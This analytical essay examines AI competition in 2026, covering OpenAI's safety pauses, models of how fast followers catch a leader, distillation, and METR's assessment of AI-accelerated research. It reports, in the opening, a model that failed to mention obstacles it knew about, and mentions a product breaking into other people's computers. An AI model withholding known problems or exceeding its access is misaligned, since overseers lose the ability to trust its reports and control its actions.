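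GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, and it isn't clear that OpenAI had solved the problem by then. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's safety report, in which the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of its behaviour but more often failed to mention obstacles it knew about. OpenAI may have judged the new model better than GPT-6.1 and safe enough to sell, but the new model was no more forthcoming than the one already on the market.

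Other companies also slowed down or made new promises. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks and later delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, although it no longer had a policy requiring it to stop unilaterally. Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a model because of safety and security concerns, but doubted that the whole industry needed to slow down. When Anthropic agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company, Altman said OpenAI would do the same. In that case, a competitor's promise led OpenAI to promise more caution too.

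### Whether the rivals gained

OpenAI doesn't seem to have lost much by pausing, since eleven days is only about an eighth of a three-month lead. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of complex professional work, at a fraction of the cost. If that is right, holding back GPT-6.1 for nearly two months didn't leave OpenAI clearly behind.

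OpenAI's rivals had more time to sell their own products. Google went on releasing Gemini models, and Anthropic was days away from listing its shares when GPT-6.2 appeared. OpenAI had postponed its listing until the following year. But Google and Anthropic would probably have followed similar schedules anyway, and Bloomberg doesn't attribute OpenAI's postponement to the pauses. The effect of lost training time is also hard to separate from the security incidents' effect on customers' trust.

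OpenAI made changes before it resumed, but the pauses weren't open-ended, and OpenAI decided for itself when it had done enough. METR and Redwood's findings suggest that an outside reviewer might have asked for more.

### What companies' behaviour can prove

Researchers can't measure the effect of rivalry directly, because they can't observe the same company without rivals. The nearest substitute is to compare a company's behaviour before and after a competitor appears, but other things change at the same time. For example, OpenAI's tests became shorter as competition increased, but they also became more automated, which may have shortened them too.

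The pauses of 2026 show that companies under competitive pressure will sometimes stop for safety, but they don't show that competition had no effect. Without rivals, OpenAI might have paused for 11 weeks instead of 11 days, or waited for METR and Redwood to check its repairs. It might equally have paused for less time, since a company has less need to reassure customers who can't switch to a rival.

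The companies also stopped after serious incidents that had already attracted public attention. Any company has commercial and legal reasons to stop when its product breaks into other people's computers, whatever it thinks about long-term safety. These cases therefore show how companies react to a visible failure, which may differ from how much they spend on preventing one.

Written policies are more revealing because they state what a company would do under different conditions. OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's revised promise both allow less caution when competitors are close or careless. Together with the experiment and the models, these policies suggest that rivalry probably reduces care somewhat, though nobody has a good estimate of how much.

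A stronger test would be a case in which a company kept a finished model off the market for months while a competitor took its customers. The closest case is GPT-6.1, but OpenAI kept selling GPT-6 Astra throughout, so it gave up an improvement rather than its main product.

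## What happens to a lead if the leader slows down or automates its research

If a leading developer stops improving its models, its followers can keep working, but they run out of new things to copy. How long the leader stays ahead then depends on how much of the followers' progress was their own. If the leader instead uses AI to speed up its research, it may advance faster than followers can copy its work.

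### How long a stopped leader stays ahead

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower that are both developing AI. The follower's progress has two parts:

follower's speed = own research + diffusion rate × gap to the leader

*Own research* is the progress the follower makes with its own chips, staff and models. It speeds up as the follower gets more computing power and as better models help with the work. The second part, *diffusion*, is everything the follower learns from the leader. The gap is the difference in capability between them, and the diffusion rate is the share of that gap the follower closes each month by learning from the leader. The follower has less to learn as the gap narrows, and nothing once it has drawn level.

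Suppose the leader gains one point a month and a follower stays six points, or six months, behind. The follower gets 0.8 of its monthly point from the leader and 0.2 from its own research. The table shows what happens if the leader then stops, using a simplified version of Gan's equation in which the follower's own research stays constant.

| Months after the leader stops | Gap in points | Monthly gain from diffusion | Monthly gain from own research |
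|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

The follower closes more than two-thirds of the gap in the first six months. The rest takes another six, because the follower has less and less to learn and ends up relying on its own research. In general:

catch-up time = ln(1 + diffusion / own research) / diffusion rate

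Diffusion and own research here are the monthly gains on the day the leader stops. A diffusion rate of 13.3 percent a month gives a result of about 12 months. In Gan's full model, where own research accelerates, a diffusion rate of 10.6 percent a month gives the same result.

The 12-month catch-up time is an assumption that Gan took from the AI Futures Project, along with the six-month lag. Gan calculated that for both figures to be true, the follower must initially get 81 percent of its progress by learning from the leader. Nobody has measured that share directly. If the lag were eight months and the catch-up time still 12, the simplified formula would give a share of only 58 percent.

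Gan also varied how much the follower depends on the leader. In every row below, the follower starts six months behind.

| Share of progress from diffusion | Own research speed, compared with the leader's | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 months |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 months |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 months |
| None | 0.71 | 6.0 months |
| None, with the leader's computing power | 1.00 | 4.4 months |

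The last follower needs less than six months because computing power doubles every six months in this scenario. It therefore has twice as much computing power as the leader had at the same level of capability, and makes the same progress faster.

The paper is a preprint by a single author, who used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the code. It is more useful for showing how copying affects the time needed to catch up than for predicting how long China would take.

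### Slowing down without stopping

In the earlier example, a leader with a six-month lead halved its speed and the follower drew level after a year, assuming that the follower's speed didn't depend on the leader's. In the simplified version of Gan's equation, the gap only shrinks from 6 points towards 2.2, so the follower never draws level. At a gap of 2.2, the follower gains 0.3 points a month from diffusion and 0.2 from its own research, which matches the leader's new speed of 0.5.

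The leader still gives something up, because with a gap of 2.2 points, the follower would catch up in less than seven months if the leader later stopped completely. If the leader slows to less than 0.2 points a month, the follower will eventually overtake it through its own research.

In the full model, the leader normally spends half of its computing power on making models more capable, but it could cut this to 0.86 percent without the follower ever overtaking it. This result depends heavily on the assumption that the follower's own research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's speed. If it ran at 42 percent, as in the third row of the table, the leader would need to spend about 9 percent of its computing power by the same formula.

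Staying ahead also doesn't guarantee safety. Gan considers a rule that makes researchers work with a model from some months earlier, much like the 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei wants. In Gan's scenario, the rule lowers the chance of a catastrophe caused by the leader from 75 to 68 percent if the follower is ignored, but raises the chance of one caused by either country from 80 to 87 percent if the follower is racing. The rule slows the leader most when models are already very capable, so the follower can catch up with an equally dangerous model and fewer precautions. If the leader keeps 5 percent of its computing power on capability and puts 25 percent into safety, the overall risk falls to 41 percent.

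During a joint pause, both countries keep acquiring chips, so a follower that secretly restarts can catch up faster the longer the pause has lasted. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two, although the capability gap hasn't changed. Inspectors would have to detect cheating more quickly with each year of the pause.

### Limiting research or delaying releases

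ChinaTalk's December 2026 analysis reaches a similar conclusion about copying by considering two ways the United States might act alone. In the first, the government limits the companies' computing power or their use of AI in research. In the second, the companies keep building at full speed but test each new model for longer before releasing it.

Limits on computing would shorten the United States' lead, but ChinaTalk doubts that they would eliminate it, because each step in capability takes several times more computing power. The Institute for Progress estimates that each halving of the American advantage in computing power shortens the lead by about 3.25 months. If American companies gave up half of their computing power, they would still have eight times as much as their Chinese rivals, and the part of their lead that comes from computing power would fall from 13 months to just under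 10. Followers would also have less to learn from American companies.

Delayed releases could lengthen the true lead. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it immediately, and a Chinese developer that learns from it matches it in July. If the company instead holds the model back until July, the Chinese developer starts learning from it six months later and might not match it until the following January. The lag measured from release dates is six months in both cases, but in the second the American company has had the capability for a year by the time the Chinese developer catches up. The effect would be smaller if the Chinese developer could do part of the work without access to the model.

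Delaying a model's public release gives the company time to test it before the public can misuse it. This isn't pacing, as ChinaTalk acknowledges, because the company's capabilities keep growing, and it can use the unreleased model to build the next one. The delay also doesn't protect anyone from accidents inside the company.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting. The second figure is the observed lag plus roughly the time the institute thinks distillation saves, so it is at least as uncertain as that estimate. Nobody knows what form a real slowdown would take.

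New defences against distillation complicate the estimate. If they work, Chinese developers are already losing much of the help they get from American releases, so a slowdown would hold them back less. If they fail, American releases will keep helping followers. ChinaTalk describes a grey market of Chinese resellers that offer access to Claude through overseas proxies. Some of these resellers also sell their customers' prompts and the model's answers as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Training on those reconstructions greatly improved other models.

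### Why today's lag can mislead

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (1 December 2026) argued that people planning a slowdown should ask how far behind Chinese models would be if the United States slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which comes from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States. The second part includes distillation, smuggled chips, purchased training environments, espionage, and the help Chinese developers get from using American models in their work.

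Gan's table shows that the division matters because a follower's lag alone doesn't determine how long it needs to catch a stopped leader. Two followers can both be six months behind today, yet one needs 12 months to catch up and the other 4.4.

However, while a slowdown by American companies would leave Chinese developers with fewer models to distil, smugglers could still bring them chips. Smugglers might even find chips easier to get if American companies bought fewer. In Gan's equation, smuggled chips speed up the follower's own research, which continues when the leader stops.

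The short pauses of 2026 do not test these predictions. OpenAI stopped some of its training for 11 days, while its American competitors kept releasing models that anyone could learn from. A useful test would require most of the leading companies to slow down long enough to affect the next generation of Chinese models.

### How automated research could widen a lead

Some people would rather widen the lead by going faster. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* lists recursive self-improvement (RSI) among the proposals for keeping the United States ahead. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a company gives much of its coding and experimentation to its AI, so the next model arrives sooner. That model does more of the work, and the one after it arrives sooner still.

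As the frontier speeds up, a lag of the same length becomes a larger gap in capability. At the recent pace of about 14 points a year on Epoch's index, a follower six months behind trails by about 7 points. If the pace doubled to 28 points a year, the same lag would be a gap of 14 points. The follower would have to double its own speed to stay six months behind, and it would still end up twice as far behind in capability.

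If the follower doesn't speed up, the lag itself grows, though not at first. In this example, the leader doubles its speed when it reaches 100 points, while a follower six months behind continues at 14 points a year.

| Months after the leader speeds up | Leader | Follower | Gap in points | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 93 | 7 | 6 months |
| 6 | 114 | 100 | 14 | 6 months |
| 12 | 128 | 107 | 21 | 9 months |
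| 24 | 156 | 121 | 35 | 15 months |

For the first six months after the leader speeds up, the follower is repeating progress that the leader made at its old speed, so the time lag stays the same while the capability gap doubles. Anyone tracking only the lag would notice the speedup six months late.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The best outside evidence on whether AI is speeding up research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between August and October, a small METR team studied Anthropic's test scores, training data and computing use, and interviewed about 15 employees. Mowshowitz quotes the report's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

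The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Its scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain this. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

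The result depends on how METR measures it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's own caveats that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case some of the apparent acceleration is a return to normal.

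Unreleased models make a large difference. Anthropic gave METR data on three, called Models 2, 3 and 4, that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic's previous estimate, made without the newest of these data, was 1.7. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace.

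Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said revealing the causes of the speed-up might give others "a roadmap" (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). Secrecy makes the report harder to check, and rivals still learn that AI can make research much faster, which may help them even without the method.

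#### How much faster the researchers must be

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why doubling the pace of progress takes far more than doubling researchers' output. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Models improve through more computing power and better methods. Suppose each normally provides half of the progress. If computing power grows no faster than usual, better methods must arrive three times as fast to double the total, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Finding those methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed of discovery rises with the square root of the researchers' work, so tripling the speed takes nine times as much work.

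Researchers also use up the easiest ideas sooner when they work faster. Cotra therefore guesses that Anthropic's researchers now need to work about ten times as fast to sustain the doubled pace. In informal polls, employees estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times, but METR considers these polls very weak evidence. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same result by hiring more people, however many it hired. A follower without comparable AI might also be unable to compensate by hiring.

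### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI has published more of its data but found less dramatic results. Its *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) tracks how often the company's agents complete research tasks without human help. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours.

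The agents are much better at some jobs than others. They succeeded in 79 percent of attempts to monitor a training run but in only 25 percent of attempts to write the software that runs finished models, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. As the agents improved, employees may have given them different tasks, so the success rates don't measure progress on a fixed test.

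*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, gives OpenAI's estimate of the overall effect of automating its research. On OpenAI's internal version of Epoch's index, its models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only about 17 percent faster than the 14 points a year Epoch found for the frontier since late 2024. Researchers said that people had supplied most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, though agents helped carry them out.

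The difference between OpenAI and Anthropic may be real, or the two indexes may not be comparable. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that benchmark trends exaggerate what AI can do in real workplaces. From June to October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly than those trends predicted. Naam's argument weakens the case for an imminent runaway, but AI can still speed up research by doing many short tasks well.

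### Whether automation will bring back long leads

Computing power is the strongest reason to expect longer leads. An automated researcher needs chips to run on and more chips for its experiments. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agents a day at customer prices, and the heaviest users about $23,000. A company with few chips can't work like this on a large scale. Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in a year as MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined. Chinese companies have many good researchers, but that advantage will matter less if AI does most of the research.

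The leader can also keep its best tools to itself. Rivals can't distil Anthropic's Models 2 to 4 or use them for their own research while only Anthropic's staff have access. If each unreleased model helps build the next, the leader may be several generations ahead of anything followers can study.

Followers also have AI tools. Chinese developers already use American models to write code and build training environments, and their own open models are only months behind. If a follower gets each level of automation six months after the leader, its research also speeds up six months later. The lag then stays at about six months, although the gap in capability still grows.

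Copying may also limit how long a lead can become. In the simplified version of Gan's equation, a leader that doubles its speed eventually widens the gap from 6 points to 13.5, but the lag grows only from 6 months to 6.8. A wider gap gives the follower more to learn, so the follower speeds up too. As long as the follower closes 13.3 percent of the gap each month, the lag can't exceed 7.5 months, however fast the leader goes.

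The leader can escape this limit by making itself harder to copy. If secrecy and better defences halved the diffusion rate, followers' lag behind the faster leader would grow to about 13.5 months. A very wide gap might also lower the rate, because a follower with too few chips can't use everything it learns. Automated research is therefore most likely to restore long leads when the leader also keeps its methods and models private.

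Diminishing returns could stop the leader from pulling away. If the difficulty of finding new methods grows faster than AI's ability to find them, the leader will slow down again and followers will close in. METR saw no serious bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months. But it isn't confident in that conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

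### How to tell which is happening

A longer lag wouldn't by itself show that automated research had restored long leads, because chip controls and defences against distillation could also lengthen it by slowing followers. Measuring the leader's and followers' rates of progress separately would help to distinguish these causes.

| What is happening | Leader's speed | Follower's speed | Lag in months |
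|---|---|---|---|
| Automation helps mainly the leader | Rises | Changes little | Grows after a delay |
| Followers automate too | Rises | Rises some months later | Changes little |
| Chip limits or defences slow followers | Changes little | Falls | Grows |
| Automation brings little extra progress | Changes little | Changes little | Changes little |

So far, the public record doesn't show that automation is mainly helping the leader. METR dates Anthropic's acceleration from October 2025. If followers had kept their old pace, a six-month lag would have grown to about nine months by October 2026, but the lag of the best open models didn't grow like that. Either followers sped up as well, or Anthropic's gains are mostly in models it hasn't released, or METR's estimate is too high. Raschka's figures for 3 December could be an early sign of a change, since Kimi K3.1 Pro was only three months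 behind but Claude Fable 5.2 had a 31-point lead. However, one launch is weak evidence because progress comes in jumps.

Researchers would need regular data on unreleased models to settle the question. OpenAI has begun to publish one such measure, *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text before it goes through later training. Its figures include an unreleased model ahead of GPT-6.2. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that publishing them shows competitors more clearly where the company stands, but thinks developers need a shared measure for safety standards. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the data but points out that perplexity misses anything a model learns in later training, and that companies' figures are hard to compare because they divide text into tokens differently.

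Anthropic's next launches will be a simpler test of whether its unreleased models explain why the lag hasn't grown. If they do, the lag should rise well above six months in 2027, once those models are public and followers are trying to match them. If followers match them within about six months, automation will have sped up the whole field without lengthening the leader's head start.
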